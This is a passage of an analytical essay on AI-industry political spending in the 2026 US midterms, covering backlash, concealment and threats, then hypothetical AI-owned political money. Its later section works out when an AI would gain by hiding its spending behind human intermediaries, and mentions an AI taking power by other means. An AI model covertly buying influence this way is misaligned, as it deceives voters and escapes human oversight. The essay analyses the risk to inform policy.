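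The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and funded by technology workers, attacked candidates of both parties who had AI-industry support, Curi (2026) reported in October in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. In July, the group had nearly $400,000 in cash, while Leading the Future had about 80 times as much, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

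### Anger about data centres

Data centres were a much bigger campaign issue than AI companies' donations. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026) reported in September that both parties had spent millions on advertisements attacking data centres. Democratic campaigns and their allies eventually spent $140 million on such advertisements, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is nearly 20 times the $7.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on general election races as of a week before the vote.

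Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that opposition to data centres helped decide important races and that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Both claims could be true even if the super PACs' spending lost no candidate any votes. People can oppose a data centre because it might raise their electricity bill or use their water, and they showed this by rejecting data centres in local ballot measures, which had no candidates for donors to support.

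Some advertisements combined complaints about data centres and wealth. Brown told Ohioans that his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires" building an enormous data centre in Wood County. He was criticising Husted for helping rich companies rather than for accepting their help in the campaign. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about costs and corruption. Voters who thought that way probably wouldn't have separated a senator's donors from his tax breaks, even if a pollster had asked them to.

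Candidates who opposed data centres didn't always win. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data centre called Stratos. Moore talked about national security and said that local people should have a say over water, but he didn't oppose the project, and he won. In the same week Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, won his state senate primary. Two primaries are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that, at least among Utah's Republicans, data centres and AI donors were separate issues.

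### What the defeated Republicans had in common

Newsweek published what looks like the best statistical evidence of a backlash. It had used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a "booster". Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, 13 were boosters. Newsweek concluded that the members keenest to speed up AI were the most likely to lose.

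That doesn't follow, because the conclusion depends on how many of the surviving Republicans were boosters. The table assumes that 200 House Republicans kept their seats and shows how the same 13 defeats could mean three different things. All its figures are invented except the 13 boosters and two others who lost.

| Boosters among the 200 survivors | Chance that a booster lost | Chance that another Republican lost |
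|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| 174 (87%) | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| 190 (95%) | 6.4% | 16.7% |

Newsweek didn't report what share of the survivors were boosters. If half were, boosters were much more likely to lose than their colleagues. If 87% were, they were equally likely to lose, and if 95% were, they were less likely to. Newsweek did report that congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centres, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so boosters were probably common in the party. But that average doesn't show how many members scored highly on the whole scale.

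Fifteen defeats are also few enough for luck to matter. If 70% of all House Republicans were boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, 15 members picked at random would still include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight.

The Senate figures are weaker still. Newsweek said that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. The figure is 60% only if Graham is included, and Newsweek mentions her for the money spent on her rather than for her score.

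Even a complete set of scores wouldn't show whether there was a donor penalty. Boosters are defined by how they vote and talk, and some may never have had help from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future's money could also go to members who would have been boosters anyway. A researcher would need to compare boosters with and without AI-industry support, in equally competitive districts, to learn whether the money itself lost votes.

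No one appears to have published such a comparison. It would be simple to set up. For each candidate with AI-industry support, the researcher could find others from the same party, in the same region, with similar records on data centres and similar results at the previous election. Then

net effect of AI support = change in margin for supported candidates − change in margin for similar unsupported candidates

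The answer would combine what the money won and what it lost. A negative number would mean that the support had backfired.

A donor penalty would be hard to detect because there are so few races to study. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, so the sample might contain five or six candidates. If results in similar districts usually differ by about five points for local reasons, an average over five candidates would have a margin of error of more than four points in either direction. A penalty of two or three points could have decided the closest of these races and still be too small to detect.

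## How donors respond to the risk of backlash

Donors who expect a backlash can act before voters do. They can stop giving, choose races that attract less attention, make their part in a campaign harder to see, or look for influence outside elections. Giving less probably reduces the political power of their money, but the other responses may only make that power less visible. The AI industry's donors did all four to some extent in 2026, though not always because they feared voters.

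### Brockman's withdrawal

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). His decision became public only when the *New York Times* obtained the message and reported it at the end of September.

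The pressure on Brockman seems to have come from his colleagues more than from voters. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's political activity for staff. The company then published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it, and Brockman sent his message ten days later. If OpenAI published soon after the preview, he wrote before Manhattan voted on June 23, so he can't have been reacting to the result of the Bores race.

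This was a backlash against the donor, but no candidate lost votes, so it wasn't a donor penalty. A donor who runs an AI company may worry more about angering staff than voters, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. A donor who made a fortune in property or oil would probably feel much less of this pressure.

Brockman's decision may also have made little difference to the 2026 elections. Stan reported after the vote that Leading the Future had just over $20 million unspent, so it wasn't short of money for advertisements. The missing $25 million would have more than doubled what it had left for 2028.

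In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that AI companies' spending on the midterms clearly wasn't working. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, Altman doubted that political money would make people like AI more and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. But Leading the Future was trying to elect friendly legislators, which it could do without making AI popular.

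Altman was also distancing OpenAI from investors who were spending heavily to prevent strict rules. But the company still sought political influence, and its lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements at every level of government.

### Safer races

The AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Sledge took this as a sign that they had realised how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centre construction.

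The 5% is a share of everything the networks spent, including on primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Even if all the general election spending had gone to competitive races, the share would have been only 14%. Leading the Future had put 31% of its general election spending into competitive races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

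A network that wants allies rather than a majority for one party has good reason to prefer safe seats anyway. Sledge himself suggested that the donors might just want a few friends in Congress, since a few members can sometimes stop a bill. Brian Roberts, a professor of government, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits." Leading the Future's spokesman told Axios in July that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Members from safe seats also tend to stay in Congress for a long time, which makes them more valuable allies.

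A change of plan would be better evidence that the donors were afraid. After the Bores race, an unnamed person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. But that same week the group announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a candidate in a competitive Republican primary in Arizona, so it was apparently still willing to spend on close races.

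AI-linked donors also spent on state elections, which get less national coverage. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new industry-linked entity paid for a burst of advertisements in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. In Texas, a PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries.

Some of this spending began too early to be an attempt to escape the anger over Bores. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had already sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida. States write many of the rules that AI companies care about, so the industry would want influence there whatever voters thought of it.

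### Less visible sources and messages

Leading the Future's two party super PACs reported paying nearly all their money to two newly formed Delaware companies. On May 5, the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, filed a complaint about this with the Federal Election Commission. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, the group accuses the super PACs of using the companies to hide who really provided their advertisements and other services. Federal law requires committees to disclose whom they pay.

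The complaint covered about $10.5 million. Of Think Big's spending, 96.8% had gone to one company, and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to the other, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. By late October, the total had passed $30 million. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had defended its tactics as legal in a statement to *Wired*, and that the FEC didn't have enough commissioners to act on the complaint.

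The complaint is about who received the money rather than who gave it. Anyone could still find Andreessen's and Brockman's names in the filings, so these payments did not lower the visibility term in the earlier formula. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that the suppliers may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation. If so, fear of a backlash had spread from the donors to the firms they hired. The center also suggests a more ordinary motive, since political consultants can lose business if politicians learn that they work for both parties.

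Like the advertisement for Chris Gober, many others funded by AI super PACs didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found this pattern in an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while the Gober advertisement called its candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

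Leaving AI out of advertisements looks like concealment, but a competent campaign would do the same even if AI were popular. Voters ranked AI last among 13 issues in the September poll for Bores's organisation, so an advertisement about Trump or the cost of living should win more votes than one about AI law. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake used the same method in 2024, with advertisements that rarely mentioned crypto.

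Secrecy is also not a reliable sign that a donor's cause is unpopular. Public First wants stricter AI rules, as most voters do, yet it hides more of its donors than Leading the Future. According to Koltai, Public First Action passed $24.3 million to the network's three super PACs. Carson said some donors worked for OpenAI or Google. If so, they may be more afraid of their employers than of voters.

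Payments to social media influencers can be even harder to see, because an influencer who doesn't disclose being paid gives viewers no source cue. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) accused Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, of using undisclosed advertisements by left-of-centre influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but its accusation relied on a report in *Wired*.

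Concealment is the clearest case of displacement. The donor spends as much as before, and the experiments with unknown sponsors suggest that the message may be more persuasive without the donor's name on it.

### Lobbying, access and threats

Donors can also seek influence after an election, when there is no longer a candidate for voters to punish. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the industry's recent political spending to late 2024, when AI companies and executives joined other businesses in giving millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration. The report also notes that companies keep spending after elections by lobbying the winners.

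Access to officials can matter as much as money. In late September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed an AI safety agreement that was only morally binding. Altman welcomed it but told Politico that he shared people's concern about the White House and technology executives preparing AI rules without Congress or the public. Voters who dislike that arrangement have no advertisement to distrust and usually no obvious candidate to vote against.

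A threat can influence a legislator even if the donor never spends anything. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model an interest group that offers to support a candidate who backs its policy and threatens to support her opponent if she refuses. In a simplified version of their model, she agrees when

c + t ≥ k

where c is the contribution she would receive, t is the contribution her opponent would otherwise receive, and k is what backing the policy would cost her, all measured in campaign dollars.

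Suppose backing a group's preferred policy would lose a candidate as many votes as $500,000 of advertising could win. Without a threat, the group has to give her $500,000 to gain her support. If she believes the group would otherwise give her opponent $450,000, it needs to give her only $50,000. If she believes it would give her opponent $500,000, the group needs to give her nothing, and public records show no sign that it influenced her.

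Threats to fund a candidate's opponent may explain why many interest groups give so little when government decisions are worth so much to them. Chamon and Kaplan's model of such threats implies that a group will give to only one side in a race, and that groups seeking narrow favours will give mainly to candidates who win easily. They found both patterns in contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. However, a group that only wanted good relations with the next member of Congress would also give to likely winners. Researchers also can't observe threats that are never carried out.

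Chamon and Kaplan studied ordinary PACs, whose contribution limits restricted both their gifts and their threats. A super PAC can threaten to spend millions. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry", because they expect the industry to spend again at the next election.

Leading the Future seems to have attacked Bores partly to make its threats believable. It announced months before the primary that it would try to stop him, and promised to oppose other politicians who supported AI rules it disliked. If the plan had worked, attacking Bores might have been enough to deter the others.

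A successful threat carries no donor penalty, because no advertisement runs and voters have nothing to find out. But a donor's threats are weaker if their attacks provoke counter-mobilisation. If an attack brings the targeted legislator r in extra money, a threat to spend t is worth only t − r. In the Bores race, Leading the Future spent about $8 million and Bores's supporters spent more than $18 million, by Politico's count. If the attack had brought in all of that support, t − r would have been about −$10 million, and a legislator might almost have welcomed being attacked.

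That overstates the case, since Public First might have helped Bores anyway. He also lost, and no legislator wants to lose, even with ample funding. Public First couldn't afford to spend as much on everyone Leading the Future might threaten, so a legislator considering an AI bill would have to guess whether help would come.

### Why quiet influence may work better

The richest Americans seldom say in public what they want from government. For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), the political scientists Page, Seawright and Lacombe searched for everything the 100 wealthiest US billionaires had said or done over about ten years on several policies, including taxes and Social Security, the public pension system. They found that 97% had said nothing about Social Security policy. Yet most had made substantial political donations, mainly to Republicans, many of whom wanted to cut benefits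 that most voters wanted to protect.

Page, Seawright and Lacombe call this "stealth politics". They argue that billionaires keep quiet because their economic views are unpopular, and that a talkative few, such as Warren Buffett, give the public a misleading idea of what the rest think. If they're right, the backlash against famous donors is a poor measure of the resistance most rich donors meet, because most of them have avoided it by keeping quiet.

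But silence can have other causes. Some billionaires may have no view on Social Security, and a person who gives to Republicans may care about abortion, Israel or the regulation of a single industry. A billionaire who owns a chain of shops may worry more about customers than voters. An internet search also misses what people say at private dinners.

The research also predates Musk's emergence as an open political donor. Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors, has published his views on AI at length. The AI industry's donors are therefore more outspoken than most of the billionaires in the study, although not in the advertisements they pay for.

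*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) suggests why quiet influence might work better. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and used newspaper coverage to measure salience, the attention voters pay to an issue. Takeover rules are technical, and most voters ignored them. Organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whether the government was on the left or right.

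According to Culpepper, politicians have little to gain from learning about a subject that voters don't follow, so they rely on experts, who often work for business. Managers can then shape the rules through lobbying and small working groups. When voters start paying attention to an issue, as they did with executive pay, politicians have a reason to oppose business, and managers lose much of this advantage.

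It's hard to show that salience caused the difference, though. Newspapers cover conflict, so strong opposition to business on an issue will lead to more coverage as well as more defeats. Takeovers may also be an unusually technical subject. And business sometimes wins highly publicized fights. In 2017, Congress cut the US corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, although polls found the tax bill unpopular.

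AI got much more public attention in 2026 than takeover rules ever did, but most of it went to data centres and jobs. On Culpepper's account, the industry should have the most trouble with those issues and the least with questions such as which models a safety law covers, how companies must test them, and whether a federal law overrides state laws. Voters who had just helped defeat "Data Center Darline" might never hear about a definition that exempted most AI companies from a bill.

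### Signs of a real loss

Some evidence suggests that the industry did lose influence. In April 2026, a group of advocacy organisations asked Democrats supported by the super PAC Leading the Future to disavow its help, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). Bleeding the Future, a campaign by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, says that more than 50 grassroots organisations have joined it in asking politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. One of the campaign's stated aims is to make the super PAC "toxic".

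A pledge can't stop a super PAC from spending, and a candidate whom Leading the Future would never have supported gives up nothing by making one. It would be more impressive if candidates in close races publicly rejected help the network was offering. Bores, Andrews and others campaigned against the industry's donors, but those donors were already helping their opponents.

Still, even an exaggerated belief in backlash can limit donors' influence. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate with an AI super PAC's backing, according to Bot Mutiny. Answers to this kind of question are a bad guide to votes, as Graham and Coppock showed, but a nervous candidate may read the poll and decide that the industry's support isn't worth having.

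Most reports that Leading the Future no longer frightens politicians come from its opponents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that the group was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the Bores race, but that politicians didn't seem to fear it much afterward. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for his side. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

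Dean Ball said it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher, with his data centre moratorium, might do the industry more harm. Ball's view is harder to dismiss because he had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI.

The laws that Congress passes should be a better test than anybody's opinion of the election, but it has passed very little. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by Transformer, describes three major proposals that members had put forward by December 4:

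| Proposal | What sets it apart | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Trahan has already revised it | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Covers only advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, which would be liable for some harm their models cause | Most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

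All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although overriding them was one of Leading the Future's main aims. The industry presumably hasn't frightened Congress into silence, since members are proposing bills like these.

But none of the three is law. The Texas Tribune reported in the spring that members of the current Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills and that all of them had stalled. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act had only one Republican supporter, though the Democrats' gains in November should make Republican votes less necessary in the House.

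### Telling lost influence from displaced influence

Spending figures give a first indication. If donors cut their visible election spending, then

share displaced = extra spending through quieter channels / cut in visible spending

For example, if AI donors spent $50 million less on elections in 2028 than in 2026, and $40 million more on lobbying and nonprofits, they would have moved 80% of the money cut from elections rather than withdrawn it. This calculation would miss donations to nonprofits that don't reveal their donors. It also ignores that a dollar of lobbying may achieve more than a dollar of advertising, and that a threat to spend can work without any spending.

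Decisions by legislators are therefore more informative than spending, particularly on subjects that voters ignore:

| What to compare | If the industry has lost influence | If its influence has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known and obscure parts of AI bills | It loses on both | It loses on data centres but wins on definitions and exemptions |
| Legislators who could face an expensive challenge and those who couldn't | Both groups support strict rules equally often | Those at risk support weaker rules, although nobody attacks them |
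| Rules when they pass and a few years later | The rules stay as strict | Exceptions and delays appear once coverage fades |

Researchers should compare members of the same party, because a Congress with many more Democrats may regulate AI more strictly even if no voter cares about donors. They would also need to know what each company wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic now support some safety requirements, so a strict law might show that the largest companies still have a lot of influence, especially if smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply.

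By December 2026, the best evidence that the AI industry had suffered a real loss was Leading the Future's apparent reluctance to attack anyone else as it had attacked Bores. If legislators now believe that an attack will bring them money and sympathy, the industry has lost a deterrent that it can't easily restore by hiding its donors, because the legislators it wants to frighten have to know about the threat. But that belief depends on Public First or someone else paying for the defence next time, and Public First gets much of its own money from the AI industry.

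## Would AI-owned money provoke a stronger reaction?

People decided how to spend all the money that the AI industry put into the 2026 elections. With AI-owned money, an AI system would control the assets itself and decide whether to spend them on politics, how much to spend and on whom, without needing anyone's approval. For example, a trading program might earn $50 million and use it to buy advertisements for a Senate candidate.

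AI-owned money is easy to confuse with two things that already happen. People fund politics with profits from AI, as the industry's donors did in 2026, and campaigns use AI tools. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number of commercials made with AI at more than 200. Almost all the available evidence concerns these two cases, and in both, people control the money.

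In September 2026, a super PAC called StarkFreedom came closer to putting AI-owned money into politics. Griffiths (2026) reported in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* that the group would use AI for research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. Its founder, the New Hampshire activist Aaron Day, planned to spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates in four close Senate races, hoping to make Republicans lose those seats. But Day had chosen that goal himself, and the AI did the work of staff and had no money of its own to donate.

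AI-owned money remains hypothetical mainly because the law doesn't recognize AI systems as legal persons that can own property. US states could change this because they have wide discretion over which entities count as legal persons, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). But judges have shown little interest in extending legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for AI in 2017, but in more recent documents, officials warn against treating AI as human.

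An AI might still control money that it didn't legally own. It could hold the passwords to a cryptocurrency account, or a company's directors could do whatever it recommended. Campaign finance filings would then name the company or its directors, and voters would learn about the AI only if somebody told them. Existing restrictions, such as the ban on foreign money, might stop an AI from giving in its own name. But as of September 2024, no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

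### Could backlash keep a rich AI in check?

There is an optimistic argument that voters would limit an AI's political power even if nobody limited its wealth:

1. An AI with modest goals would seek influence lawfully, because breaking the law would put those goals at risk.
2. If it spent money openly, voters would turn against the candidates it supported.
3. The more it spent, the stronger their reaction would be.
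4. Past some point, more wealth would therefore bring it no more political power, and it would have no political reason to keep accumulating.

"Modest" here means that the AI wants something limited, such as enough computing power to continue its work, and does not want to run the country.

Such an AI would plausibly obey the law, since it would have little to gain from a crime and a lot to lose. But people commit fraud for small sums, so a small goal doesn't guarantee honest methods. The AI would also need a lawful way to seek influence. If the law barred AI systems from political spending, an AI that wanted influence would have to give up or work through people.

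The argument also doesn't cover an AI with large ambitions. If an AI could take power by other means, losing a few Senate races would hardly matter to it, so backlash would offer the least protection against the most dangerous systems.

Even a modest AI might respond to an angry public by hiding. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that $25 million openly spent wins five points by persuasion. If the candidate loses eight points when voters know an AI is paying, open spending leaves the candidate three points worse off. The AI could instead give the money to people who agree to spend it as their own. If they keep a fifth for themselves, the remaining $20 million still wins about 4.5 points. Let q be the chance that voters find out before the election, and suppose they then punish the candidate by 12 points because of the deception:

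expected gain from hiding = 4.5 − 12q

Hiding the money gives the AI a net gain as long as the chance of exposure, q, is below about 37%. Making voters angrier about openly spent AI money doesn't change this threshold. If the penalty for open spending rose from eight points to 20, hiding would bring the same net gain as before, and the AI would have more reason to choose it over spending openly. At a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty for being caught would have to reach about 45 points to cancel the gain, which is hard to imagine in any election.

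A strong reaction against AI systems that spend their money openly could punish those systems and spare the ones that hide their spending. Investigators would have to find hidden spending often enough to deter it.

The optimist can reply that an AI would need human helpers, and any of them could reveal the secret. If each helper independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 18% with ten helpers, and with 24 it is high enough that hiding is no longer worth the risk. An AI that wanted to spend huge sums might need that many people. But a single super PAC can spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps only two or three people would have to know where the money came from.

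The reaction to an AI's open spending might keep growing with the amount even after every voter knew about the donor. Voters may have a special reason to care about the amount when the donor is an AI, because a larger sum is evidence of how powerful the AI has become. But voters might get used to AI donors after a few elections. Several AI systems could also each support a few candidates with smaller sums, so that none became as notorious as Musk.

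Wealth can also be used for lobbying and threats, so accumulating more would still be useful even if campaign spending lost votes. Harm to the donor might be a better reason for restraint. An AI that sold services could lose customers, as Tesla did. Congress could also respond by forbidding AI systems to control assets, which would harm an AI far more than one wasted campaign. That risk would deter an AI only if it thought its spending might provoke Congress, and if it couldn't prevent the law by spending more.

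### Reasons to expect a stronger or weaker reaction

An AI system can't vote, isn't a citizen and doesn't live anywhere, so it might seem like a more extreme outsider than an out-of-state donor. In the earlier experiment with invented candidates for governor, out-of-state money was the only kind that still put people off after they had learned the candidates' politics. But corporations can't vote either, and Americans dislike corporate money without always voting against the candidates who benefit from it.

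Fear of losing control is more specific to AI. In a November 2026 survey of 1,344 US adults, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 61% of 1,000 registered voters thought humans would keep little or no control over an AI smarter than people at nearly everything. A voter with that fear might see an AI's campaign donation as a sign that humans are already losing control.

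People also distrust AI as a source of advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73% said AI tools shouldn't be allowed to recommend how people should vote, and 8% said they should be. Buying a campaign advertisement is one way to make such a recommendation. Many people also dislike the idea of AI having authority over them. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

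People may fear the humans behind AI more than AI itself. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If voters believed that an AI system was independent, they might object to it less than to the company that built it, but many would probably assume that the company still controlled it.

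Shared benefits could also soften the reaction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs. If an AI had helped to cure a disease and then supported candidates who promised to fund more medical research, voters might welcome its support.

It's less clear that familiarity would help. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who use AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68%. Attitudes towards AI got worse over roughly the same period. In *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, Gault (2026) reported that more than 82% of respondents to a Sentience Institute survey expected sentient machines to be harmful to humans, up from 69% in 2021. He writes that people dislike AI more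 the more they interact with it, but the Sentience Institute questioned a new sample each time. Its surveys therefore show that use and dislike rose together, not whether people who used AI more came to dislike it.

Dependence on AI services would protect an AI donor from a boycott more than from voters. A company that relied on an AI system for its accounts and customer service couldn't drop it as easily as Tesla's customers changed cars. But its employees could still vote against the AI's candidate without losing anything themselves, and resentment at depending on the system might encourage them to.

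The main reason for a weak reaction may be that an AI could support policies voters already like. It could read every available poll and spend only on candidates with popular positions. Voters who liked those positions might overlook the donor, as Bores's supporters in Manhattan perhaps did.

### Votes for candidates who promised to let AI decide

A few people have run for office promising that an AI would make decisions or help voters make them:

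| Candidacy | Election | Votes | Share | Who would have held office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Steve | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 | 0.3% | Steve Endacott |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, August 2024 | 327 | 3.0% | Victor Miller |
| Gaitana IA | Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress, March 2026 | Under 3,000 | Under 2% | Two human candidates |

Endacott lived in Rochdale, more than 200 miles from Brighton. ITV's *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024) reported that the AI would talk to constituents at any hour and create policies, and Endacott would attend Parliament to carry them out. He finished last of eight candidates, 78 votes behind the Official Monster Raving Loony Party, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

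Endacott's last-place finish doesn't show that voters detested the idea. The candidate just above him, from the small Social Democratic Party, had no AI and got only five more votes. A candidate who would have won 0.4% anyway can't lose many votes to a backlash. Endacott had also finished last without the AI, as a Conservative in a local election in 2022, according to WhoCanIVoteFor's *AI Steve*.

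According to *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024), Victor Miller promised to be a "meat avatar" for VIC, a chatbot he had built using OpenAI's technology. VIC's name didn't appear on the ballot, and Laramie County insisted in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that no AI candidate was running and that only registered voters could run. Some of Miller's 327 supporters may therefore have known nothing about the chatbot, and others may have voted for it as a joke.

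Colombia's ballot offered voters the option "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*. But Gaitana was meant to organise people's proposals and let them vote on bills, with the humans in Congress following the result. Acosta (2026), in *‘Gaitana IA’*, thought the low vote suggested that many people were sceptical of the new approach. Perhaps they were, but they may also never have heard of Gaitana, or have preferred a candidate from a better-known Indigenous movement.

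These results have little bearing on how voters would react to AI-owned money. None of the AI systems gave anyone money, and all the candidates were so obscure that they could have lost for that reason alone. Voting for one of them also meant accepting a much larger role for AI than voting for an experienced senator with an AI among her donors would.

### Whether people discount what an AI writes

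Experiments with AI labels provide better evidence, because researchers can keep the message the same and change only its supposed author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues did this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each person read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, which concerned research on cooling the climate, importing medicines, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for users' posts.

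Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. The AI label made them 1.0 point less persuasive than the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less persuasive to 0.8 points more). Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference.

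Most people noticed the labels, and about 95% of those who read that an AI was the author believed it, so inattention and disbelief don't explain the weak effect. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate penalty. A loss of 2.9 points would be about 30% of the average effect, which we would have considered substantial in the earlier advertising experiments. Older people also responded about three points less well to the AI label than to the human label, which matters because they vote more.

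Other studies found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities to messages with an AI label. A third found little penalty for AI authorship if the messages matched readers' personalities. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can say that an AI's argument is unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues would have detected this shift because they asked for people's views twice.

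Labels may do more damage to political ads. Wilson's *The Disclaimer Effect* describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that an AI disclaimer reliably lowered an ad's credibility, even when the ad was made without AI. According to the foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood*, the study used realistic ads and varied the size and wording of the disclaimers. Political consultants have an interest in showing that compulsory disclaimers work badly, and an ad that loses credibility doesn't necessarily lose the candidate votes. Still, the result is a reason not to apply the findings on college athletes' pay directly to a Senate campaign.

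All these experiments are about who wrote a message, whereas the question with AI-owned money is who paid for it. People can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but they may wonder what a donor expects in return. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had strong views about, described the AI as an expert, and ran their experiment two years before the backlash of 2026. None of their messages asked anyone to vote for a candidate.

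### Attitudes to AI in campaigns and to AI rights

Polls from 2026 show that many voters object to campaigns' use of AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reported the results of an AAPC Foundation survey of 1,568 likely voters in October:

| Campaign's use of AI | Unacceptable without disclosure | Unacceptable with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
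| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
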